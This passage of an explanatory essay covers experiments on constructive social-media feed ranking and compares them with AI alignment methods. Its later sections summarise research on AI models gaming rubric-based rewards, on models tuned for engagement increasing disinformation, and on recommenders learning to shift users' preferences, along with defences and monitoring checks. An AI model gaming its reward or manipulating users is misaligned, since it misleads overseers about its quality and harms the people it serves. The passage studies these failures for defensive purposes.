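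*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level, and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. For an effect of 0.03, *n* is 2 × 7.84 / 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

Surveying people before the experiment can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Someone who strongly dislikes the other party in September will probably still dislike it in January, and researchers who know her first answer can adjust for much of the lasting difference between her and other people. If the correlation between first and last answers is *r*, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*². The last column below assumes an *r* of 0.8.

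| Effect, in standard deviations | People per group, one survey | People per group, surveys before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 6,300 |
| 0.06 | 4,400 | 1,600 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 560 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 140 |

These figures include only people who answer the last survey. If only 40 per cent answer it, as in the Challenge, researchers must start with nearly 16,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.03, even with a survey beforehand.

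Each feed in the Challenge had about 1,400 people, too few for the asterisks in the results table to be a good guide to which feed works best. If all five feeds had the same true effect of 0.027, then going by the margins of error in the paper, each would have had roughly a one in three chance of passing the 5 per cent test, and one or two would probably have passed. Two actually passed, so the table looks much as it would if the feeds were equally good.

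An individual feed also needed an estimate of at least 0.033 to pass. If the true effect was 0.027, the estimate for any feed that passed was too high.

Comparing the feeds directly is no more helpful. The news feed had the largest estimated effect on polarization, 0.044, and the feed of posts that both parties might value had the smallest, 0.011. Allowing for the control group that the two feeds share, the gap of 0.033 has a margin of error of about 0.04 in either direction, so the feed with the smaller estimate may be the better one. The lead researcher says the experiment was too small to tell the feeds apart.

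Even with more participants, the comparison would not have been entirely fair, because people in the groups that started later had weeks less of the new ranking before the final survey. The Jigsaw feeds started in early September and the others in October, and on Facebook the feeds that added posts started later still.

### Turning down the most extreme accounts

Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues could test one without a browser extension. Nature published the results in 2026. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the team recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each person one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed put the newest posts first, and another ranked posts by engagement,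 much as the big platforms do. The third, which the team calls "diversified extremity", reduced the reach of extreme users and people who post constantly.

The engagement feed contained roughly 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election and nearly 80 per cent more after it. The diversified feed had less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed. After the election, people using the diversified feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people using the engagement feed did. These results compare the diversified feed with the engagement feed, so they don't show that it is better than the newest-first feed.

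Northwestern's two descriptions of the study conflict on how the diversified feed worked. The press office says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says the team made no decisions about content and only evened out users' influence. If the software demoted toxic posts directly, a drop in toxicity shows only that it worked as intended. If it just evened out influence and toxicity still fell, a platform could make its feed less toxic without judging what anybody writes. That would avoid many of the problems with rubrics, but it would also reduce the reach of a campaigner who posts all day for a good reason.

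The weekly surveys asked what people thought the others in their network believed. Those on the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party, particularly after the election. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, but the two accounts disagree about the direction of the error. Northwestern quotes Brady saying that people underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that people thought their network tolerated such posts less than it did. Both say the result surprised the researchers. Kellogg Insight's version is more surprising, since one might expect seeing a lot of abuse to make it look normal. Brady's explanation is that abuse often appears alongside people's objections to it.

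A calm feed can also mislead people. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies in which 7,295 people used a simulated social network. A bridging algorithm reduced moral and emotional political posts, but people underestimated how common some of them were. A councillor who reads only such a feed might not realize how angry residents are about the buses.

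The engagement feed on Bluesky did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. But with about 670 people per feed, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.15 standard deviations or more, five times the size of the effect on polarization in the Challenge. The researchers caution that Bluesky's users lean left and that the experiment lasted only two months.

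### Would a whole platform see larger effects?

An effect of 0.03 standard deviations is small. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarization, mostly one-off exercises, narrowed the gap on the thermometer by an average of 5.4 degrees. A feed narrowed it by 1.5 degrees, but it could affect everyone on a platform every day. The researchers also expect, for three reasons, that the effect would be larger if a platform adopted one of their feeds for everybody.

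One argument is that the experiment didn't cover people's phones. Participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites through the extension, while more than half said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media. The new ranking therefore reached only a small part of what many of them read. This is probably the best of the three arguments. But in the experiment on X, a small change to the feed moved people about as far as a large one, so a feed that covers ten times as many minutes may have far less than ten times the effect.

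They also expect people to influence one another. Someone who feels less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, which would make their friends' feeds calmer too. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered people can't measure this effect, because hardly any of their friends are in it.

Finally, authors may change what they write. A feed that favors constructive posts would give politicians and journalists a reason to write them, but also a reason to write posts that only look constructive. An experiment on a few thousand readers gives them too little reason to do either, so a filter that performed well in the Challenge could do worse once people know how it works.

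The side effects could grow too. If changing the ranking only on people's computers makes their experience slightly worse, changing it on their phones as well may make it noticeably worse, and some may leave for a platform with a livelier feed. The experiments didn't measure any of this. The case for larger effects rests on plausible reasoning and studies of how people behave in networks, and nobody has compared a platform that adopted such a feed with one that didn't.

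A platform could get closer to an answer by assigning whole towns at random, changing the ranking in 50 towns and leaving 50 others alone. Dana, her neighbours and the councillors would then all get the same kind of feed, and the result would include their influence on one another. But people in the same town have a lot in common, so assigning 100 towns provides much less information than assigning their residents one by one. Politicians and celebrities with national audiences would also keep writing for both groups.

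Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building open-source ranking tools for Bluesky and related apps. People could then use re-ranked feeds outside an experiment, but because they would have chosen those feeds themselves, the team would still need random assignment to measure the feeds' effect.

### Holding some users back

A platform can run longer and larger tests than any outsider. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms test continuously with holdout groups. A holdout group is a set of users the company exempts from changes for a fixed period.

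A platform with 100 million users could pick 1 per cent of them at random in January and keep their ranking unchanged while everyone else gets each new version during the year. In December, the company would compare the million people in this holdout group with the rest. If the changes have made the feed more engaging but worse for users over time, the difference may show up in survey answers or in the share of people who have left, even if each change looked like an improvement in its first two weeks.

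Moehring and colleagues want these tests to last at least 12 months, because companies reward product teams for gains in usage over weeks or quarters. A short test can miss later effects, as when YouTube's demotion of trashy videos cut watch time at first but later raised it. The researchers also want platforms to publish the combined results and let an independent auditor verify them. The auditor could check, for example, whether the company had quietly left people who stopped using the app out of the results, which would make any feed look better.

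A general holdout measures the combined effect of a year's changes. If a platform adds a constructiveness term in March and raises the weight of replies in June, the two effects may cancel out, leaving no difference in December. To learn what the constructiveness term did, the company would need a separate group that gets every change except that one. People in a holdout group also still read posts by authors who are writing for the new ranking, so the comparison misses the ranking's effects on authors and friends, as the browser experiments did.

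The result also depends on what the company measures. Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms disclose how they measure long-term value to users. If a company tracks only visits and minutes, a year-long test will measure more precisely how often people come back, but it won't show whether they dislike their neighbours less or understand the budget. The company would have to survey people to find out. If it did so at the start and end of the year, about 6,300 answers from each group would be enough to detect an effect as small as the one in the Challenge. A platform with a million people in its holdout group could easily collect that many.

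## How such filters compare with methods for aligning AI models

Developers of AI assistants have much the same problem as the builders of a constructive feed. They can't write down the right answer to every question, so they train the software on a proxy for quality that is easier to calculate. Their methods have counterparts in ranking, and the ways those methods fail suggest what could go wrong with a feed after it has passed its tests.

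### Ratings and written principles

One common method starts with people comparing two answers to the same question and choosing the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, the usual formula is:

Chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that chance to 73 per cent. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The small model that Facebook uses to predict survey answers about Reels serves the same purpose in a feed as the reward model, because it extends a limited number of human judgments to videos nobody was asked about.

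Developers also write down what a good answer should do and have a model check each answer against the list. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes how researchers have used such rubrics to train models on open-ended tasks, with criteria written for each task. In the version that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, each criterion *k* has a weight *w*ₖ, and *s*ₖ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

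Reward = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … )

The town's specification for budget posts works the same way, with four criteria of equal weight. The post about the 5.40 bus names a budget item and gives a reason, so its reward would be 0.5. If the town doubled the weight of giving a source, the reward for the bus post would drop to 0.4 and the reward for the explainer that cites page 12 would rise to 0.6.

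### Where the comparison fails

An assistant usually answers one person at a time, though *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that it still has several principals, meaning people whose goals it should serve. But a feed also divides its users' attention among the people who post. If Dana spends five minutes on one neighbour's post, she has five fewer minutes for another's, whereas a good answer from an assistant takes no readers away from anyone.

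A feed also has to rank posts that other people have written. An assistant can learn to write politely if its rude answers get a low reward, but a ranking system that gives every post about the budget a low score still has to put one of them first.

Perhaps the most important difference is who learns from the score. In AI training, a single model does, and if the results are bad, the developer can stop and go back to an earlier copy. In a feed, authors also learn from the score. They have their own aims, and once they have learned to write for the ranking, nobody can undo that learning.

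### When authors learn to sound constructive

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. Suppose people write 100 budget posts each month, and the town's feed shows residents the 20 with the highest rubric scores. Informative posts score 3 out of 4 on the rubric, and residents rate their quality at 8 out of 10. Ordinary posts score 1 on the rubric and 3 for quality.

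Some authors then notice which posts do well and start writing posts such as "Page 12 has £9,000 for benches, which is why I'm voting no. Isn't it time we asked questions?" This post names an amount, a source and a reason and ends with a question, so it scores 4. Residents learn no more from it than from the ordinary posts it replaced, and rate it 3.

| | Launch | Month 1 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
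| Informative posts | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Ordinary posts | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Posts written for the score | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Average score, all posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Average quality, all posts | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Average score, top 20 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Average quality, top 20 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |

By the third month the average score has risen by more than half, but the posts in general are no better. The posts residents see are much worse, because the imitations have pushed out every informative post. A team that watched only the score would think this was the feed's best month.

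The same thing happens when the learner is an AI model. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites research in which training against a learned reward model eventually lowered the reward measured by a separate, more trusted model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training against a rubric. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's when they judged the answers as a whole. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were wordier, less relevant and less accurate. Better judges didn't solve this, because they were already applying the rubric correctly and the rubric didn't penalize those faults enough.

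### What the score leaves out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract, because both require turning a goal into terms that can't cover everything. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that optimizing such an incomplete version of a goal can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes.

They illustrate the result with a feed. People value its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of its community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more expensive, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the score, so the system maximizes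 those two. The starting values below are invented.

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system improves the feed, because the two things it measures had been neglected. Then each further gain in those two reduces diversity and well-being by more than the gain is worth, and the feed ends up worse than it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern whichever two of the four things the designers choose to measure.

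In this example the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. The general theorem is harsher. Whatever level of total value someone names, however low, the system will eventually push the world below it. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- People always prefer more of each thing they value.
- The things compete for limited resources, so increasing one indefinitely means reducing another indefinitely.
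- Going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad overall. This is true, for example, if each extra unit of something adds less and less value compared with what it costs.
- At least one thing missing from the score can fall far enough to outweigh all the gains.
- The system pursues the same score forever and gets as close to the maximum as possible.

A real feed doesn't meet all of the theorem's conditions. Platforms change their weights often, users can leave, and an informative post may add to the community's well-being instead of competing with it. The theorem also doesn't show how soon the decline begins, so a platform might stop optimizing well before it. Even so, a constructive score is no safer than clicks if it leaves out something people care about. For example, a feed that maximized the town's rubric for every post would eventually contain no posts about puppies, jokes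 or birthday wishes.

The paper offers two remedies. One is to stop the system from affecting anything the score leaves out. Rearranging only the budget posts and leaving the puppy in its place is a small version of this. The other is to keep revising the score, each time choosing to score the things that currently add the most value for the resources they use. This reliably helps only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. It also assumes people know what they value most at the moment, which platforms have found hard to learn from surveys.

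### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its News Feed in January 2018 to promote what it called meaningful social interactions. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that, according to internal documents, the company was also worried about a decline in comments and original posts.

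Hagey and Horwitz describe the points system Facebook used to measure how "meaningful" an interaction was. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the change rewarded divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. Its posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

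Political parties told Facebook's researchers something similar. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works".

These accounts come from people with something to gain. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent, and a party that has turned nasty may want to blame an algorithm. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The change also did some good, since users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful. But the complaints came from several countries, and Facebook's own data scientists reached the same conclusion about publishers and parties.

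Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) have since looked for the effect in a larger set of data. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, they collected posts from public pages and groups followed by 1,115 Americans. In the year after the change, the political share of these posts was 15.5 per cent higher than expected from earlier trends, although the number of political posts had barely changed. They conclude that Facebook filtered out non-political posts that drew little engagement. But they counted the posts that were published, not the posts users saw. Their figures may therefore show that non-political pages posted less, perhaps because their posts had stopped reaching people. The researchers also caution that other changes and events overlapped with this one.

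Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* finds that a 2018 Facebook update increased misinformation and polarization in the news people consumed by making echo chambers more common. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents a theoretical model in which giving more weight to likes and reshares also spreads misinformation, because user behaviour and ranking reinforce each other.

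Authors don't respond this strongly to every change. In 2021 Facebook began to demote news and political content, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that news became less visible. Yet Zaman and colleagues estimate that the number of political posts fell by only about half a per cent. Perhaps authors are more willing to copy a style that wins readers than to give up a subject they care about.

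### Ranking as selection

In a November 2026 commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" for posts. The comparison helps explain why experiments can find little change in individual readers' beliefs while the supply of posts gets worse for everybody. The commentary doesn't measure the size of the effect.

Authors can only respond to what they think the ranking rewards. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research in which some creators believed that algorithms favour provocative posts, so they made clickbait or conspiracy videos. Some thought that toxic comments helped them. A platform that has stopped rewarding anger may therefore keep getting angry posts until authors notice. This gives a platform that wants a constructive feed a reason to announce the change and show authors examples of posts that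 did well.

Creators' adaptation can also benefit readers. In the economic model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a platform can refuse to show posts below a certain quality, which gives creators a reason to improve. The platform may then show some people posts that aren't worth their time, because the extra audience encourages creators to make better work that other people enjoy. Dana might get a long explainer she doesn't need so that its author keeps writing for neighbours who do. An AI assistant never has to trade one user's interests against another's in this way.

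### Machine-written posts

Authors used to need months of trial and error to learn what a ranking rewards. If a platform publishes its rubric, an author can now give it to a language model and ask for a post that meets every criterion. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* ranked comments by the plain average of seven published Jigsaw attributes, a score that would be easy to game this way.

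Even crude methods can raise a post's score. Suppose an author has a model write 20 drafts, scores them with the same kind of classifier the platform uses, and posts the best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above a typical draft. Readers may benefit too, because if the correlation between score and quality among the drafts is 0.5, the winner's quality will on average be about 0.9 standard deviations higher. But if the drafts differ only in phrasing, the correlation could be close to zero, and the author gets a much higher rank for a post that is no better.

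*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when many authors do this repeatedly. The simulation started with documents on 20 queries in each of six fields, including news, debate and retail. One AI model ranked the documents, and the software picked the five measurable features, such as length or number of citations, that best identified the top tenth. A second model rewrote some of the other documents to be more like the top tenth, with instructions to keep the facts the same. A third model judged quality. The researchers repeated the cycle for 20 rounds without changing the ranking model.

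In all six fields, resembling the winners became a poorer sign of quality. The correlation between resemblance and quality fell by 0.068 on average, and by 0.107 for web documents. When the researchers had the model rewrite documents towards randomly chosen features instead, the correlation fell much less or rose slightly, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the drop.

The decline was modest, and the correlation was still positive at the end. Average quality barely changed in several fields and rose in retail. So the ranking became a weaker signal of quality without the documents getting much worse, as in the first months of the town's feed. Real authors might do more damage, since nobody requires them to stay factual. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tuned language models to win over simulated social media audiences. Engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per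 cent, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Those models were competing for engagement rather than for a constructiveness score, and a rubric that checked sources might have limited the disinformation.

A feed could borrow several defences from AI developers. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random selection of criteria at each step of training, so no two steps use the same rubric. A feed could score each day's posts on two of the town's four features, chosen at random that morning. *RubricArmor* looks for faults in a rubric and repairs them before training. The town could ask a language model for posts that get full marks but give the reader no information, then rewrite the rubric until the model can no longer produce them. *MetaRubric* keeps revising the criteria in response to the trained model's errors while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require.

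Each defence makes the feed harder to game, but frequent changes also make it harder for honest authors to understand. The resident who wrote about the 5.40 bus already has reason to suspect the ranking, and a score that depends on the day of the week won't reassure her. It makes sense to start by testing the rubric before launch, which avoids this problem.

### Changing users to suit the feed

A ranking system can raise its score by changing readers as well as authors. Suppose Dana spends five minutes a visit on a mixed feed, or 50 minutes over ten visits. If the feed instead shows her mostly political jibes, she stays only three minutes on each of the first four visits. By then she has come to enjoy political fights, and she stays eight minutes on each of the remaining six visits, for a total of 60 minutes.

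A system that maximizes engagement on the next visit will choose the mixed feed, but one that learns by trial and error which sequence of posts brings the most minutes over ten visits will choose the jibes, even if nobody programs it to manipulate her. This complicates the case for making platforms plan further ahead. Long tests reveal harm that short ones miss, but rewarding a system for long-run engagement also gives it a stronger incentive to change its users.

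Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to detect such changes before launch:

1. Collect records of the lists of items that users saw and what they chose from each.
2. Train a model to predict a user's next choice. The model must first estimate the user's current preferences and then derive the choice from them.
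3. Simulate the new recommender. The model estimates a user's preferences, the recommender offers a list, and the model picks an item. The software adds this pick to the user's history and repeats the process.
4. Compare the resulting preferences with "safe" ones, meaning preferences that the designers have no particular reason to distrust.

Carroll and colleagues use two safe baselines for comparison: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would develop if a recommender chose items at random, which they call natural shifts. To penalize unwanted change, they train the recommender on the sum of three values: how much users like its items according to their current, initial and natural preferences. If a recommender turns Dana into a fan of jibes, the jibes it recommends score high on Dana's current preferences but low on the other two.

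They tested this on simulated users whose preferences could drift and whose choices were more predictable in some states than in others. The table shows the average results when the recommenders could train directly on these users.

| Items judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
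| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those that were easiest to satisfy. Judged by users' original preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less, so making a system less far-sighted only partly solves the problem.

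The penalty worked, but engagement fell by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though few companies would accept it willingly. The high sum in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the system to maximize it.

A real platform would have to rely on the learned model of its users. When the researchers did so, the penalized recommender still scored higher than the unpenalized one, but the model overestimated the unpenalized recommender's sum as 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A company could use such a model to choose between two recommenders, but not to certify that either is safe. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and real users may change in more complicated ways.

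### Which preferences count?

Neither of the safe comparisons is neutral. If Dana has used a ranked feed for ten years, her "initial" preferences on the day of the test already reflect that feed. Using them as the standard would also penalize a feed for getting her interested in the budget. A random feed depends on what people post, so in a town where most posts are jibes, developing a taste for jibes would count as natural. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences of someone who could see and process all the available content, but nobody can collect data on such a person.

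The problem is more serious for a constructive feed, because changing people is often part of its purpose. A feed meant to reduce hostility succeeds if readers come to want fewer attacks on the other party, but the penalty would count that change as a side effect. Asking users afterwards whether they are glad of the change doesn't solve this, because the feed has already changed the people answering. It would be fairer to tell people beforehand what the feed is meant to do and ask whether they want it, then ask again later, since a change they agreed to and still endorse is easier to defend than one they only discovered.

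Evidence from real users shows that feeds can change people, but not that a system has learned to change them because doing so improves its results. In the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to the ranked feed changed some political opinions and began following conservative activists. Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) notes that the ranked feed also increased engagement. One would expect both effects from a system that had learned to change its users, but also from one that predicts clicks and changes opinions by accident. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test a recommender that optimizes for short-term results against one that optimizes for long-term results, using real people. X has no obvious reason to allow such a test.

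### Would better feeds help to align more capable AI?

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) argued mainly that work on aligning recommenders would help researchers align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. The essay was written for effective altruists, who try to find the causes where their work does the most good. Recommenders and AGI both have to learn from scarce human feedback, understand goals that people express in words, explain their choices and resist manipulation. Recommenders already have billions of users and determined adversaries, so researchers could use them to find out quickly which ideas work.

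Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10 per cent of the problem of aligning AGI, though they could also imagine 0.1 per cent or 90 per cent. They estimated a chance of about 30 per cent that their whole model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the evidence of harm from recommenders was weak, and Vendrov and Nixon later added a note agreeing. Shah argued that without a clear problem to fix, a change could as easily do harm as good. For example, people might use a plain-language feed to look for proof that their opponents are terrible. Shah also thought that anyone mainly interested in AGI should work on AGI.

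An engineer on Netflix's recommender objected that people would surely choose Netflix's suggestions over random ones, so in that sense the system was already aligned, and that it was unclear how to measure anything better. Other commenters doubted that a lack of research was the obstacle, since the software already did what companies wanted. Vendrov and Nixon themselves warned that people who trust a well-behaved feed might trust more dangerous AI too readily, and that the same tools that reduce anger could be used to increase it.

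Shah's point about harm is weaker now that randomized experiments on X have shown that ranking affects political opinions and feelings about the other party, though the effects are small. Surveys, rubrics and long-term tests each give only a partial answer to the engineer's question about measurement.

The main claim has held up less well. So far, language models seem mostly to have helped recommenders, not the other way round. Builders of constructive feeds use general language models to apply their rubrics, and those models made the conversational recommender that Vendrov and Nixon imagined practical. Researchers who study how models exploit rubrics can now do so on the models themselves, without a feed. Researchers can still learn from recommenders how a score holds up when millions of people with conflicting interests adapt to it for years, which is hard to study in a laboratory. That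 is a good reason for AI researchers to study what happened at Facebook. But it is a weak basis for an estimate of 1 to 10 per cent, and someone who wants better feeds has enough reason to work on them anyway.

### Signs of failure after launch

AI developers check for this kind of failure by grading the same answers with two judges. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* scores the model's answers with the judge used in training and with a stronger judge from a different model family. It tracks the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger one rejects.

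A feed's team can do the same with people. Suppose residents recheck 100 posts from the top of the town's feed against its four criteria, making 400 decisions. If in 60 of them the residents find that a post fails a criterion the software had marked as met, the share is 15 per cent. A rise to that level from 5 per cent at launch would suggest that authors have learned to fool the software.

That check can't detect a fault in the rubric, because the residents are applying the same rubric. Without seeing the rubric, they should also answer a broader question, such as whether the post taught them anything useful. The posts should come from the top of the feed, since an average over all posts can stay level while the ones people see get worse.

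| Warning sign | How to look for it | What may be happening |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise but residents' ratings don't | Monthly ratings of top posts by people who haven't seen the rubric | Authors are writing for the score |
| Posts start to look alike | Counts of stock questions, page references and repeated phrases | Authors or their software have found a formula |
| The best authors post less | Activity of the authors whom residents rated highest at launch | Imitators are taking their readers |
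| Something outside the rubric declines | Questions about humour, range of opinion and whether people feel welcome | The score leaves out something residents value |
| One group loses readers | Reach by dialect, language and side of the vote | The classifier or the rubric is biased |
| Readers' interests narrow | Topics and accounts they choose, compared with a holdout group | The feed is changing what people want |

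A holdout group won't reveal the first three problems, because its members read posts by the same authors. The team needs to compare against measurements from before the launch.

A team also needs to decide in advance what it will do about a bad result. Facebook's surveys showed in the summer of 2018 that many users thought their feeds had got worse. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the company waited until spring 2020 to reduce the part of its formula that boosted posts likely to do well when reshared, and then mainly for civic and health information. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the score that was causing the problem. A team can avoid this by agreeing before launch how far residents' ratings may fall before it restores the old ranking, and by giving the decision to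 someone whose own success doesn't depend on the score.
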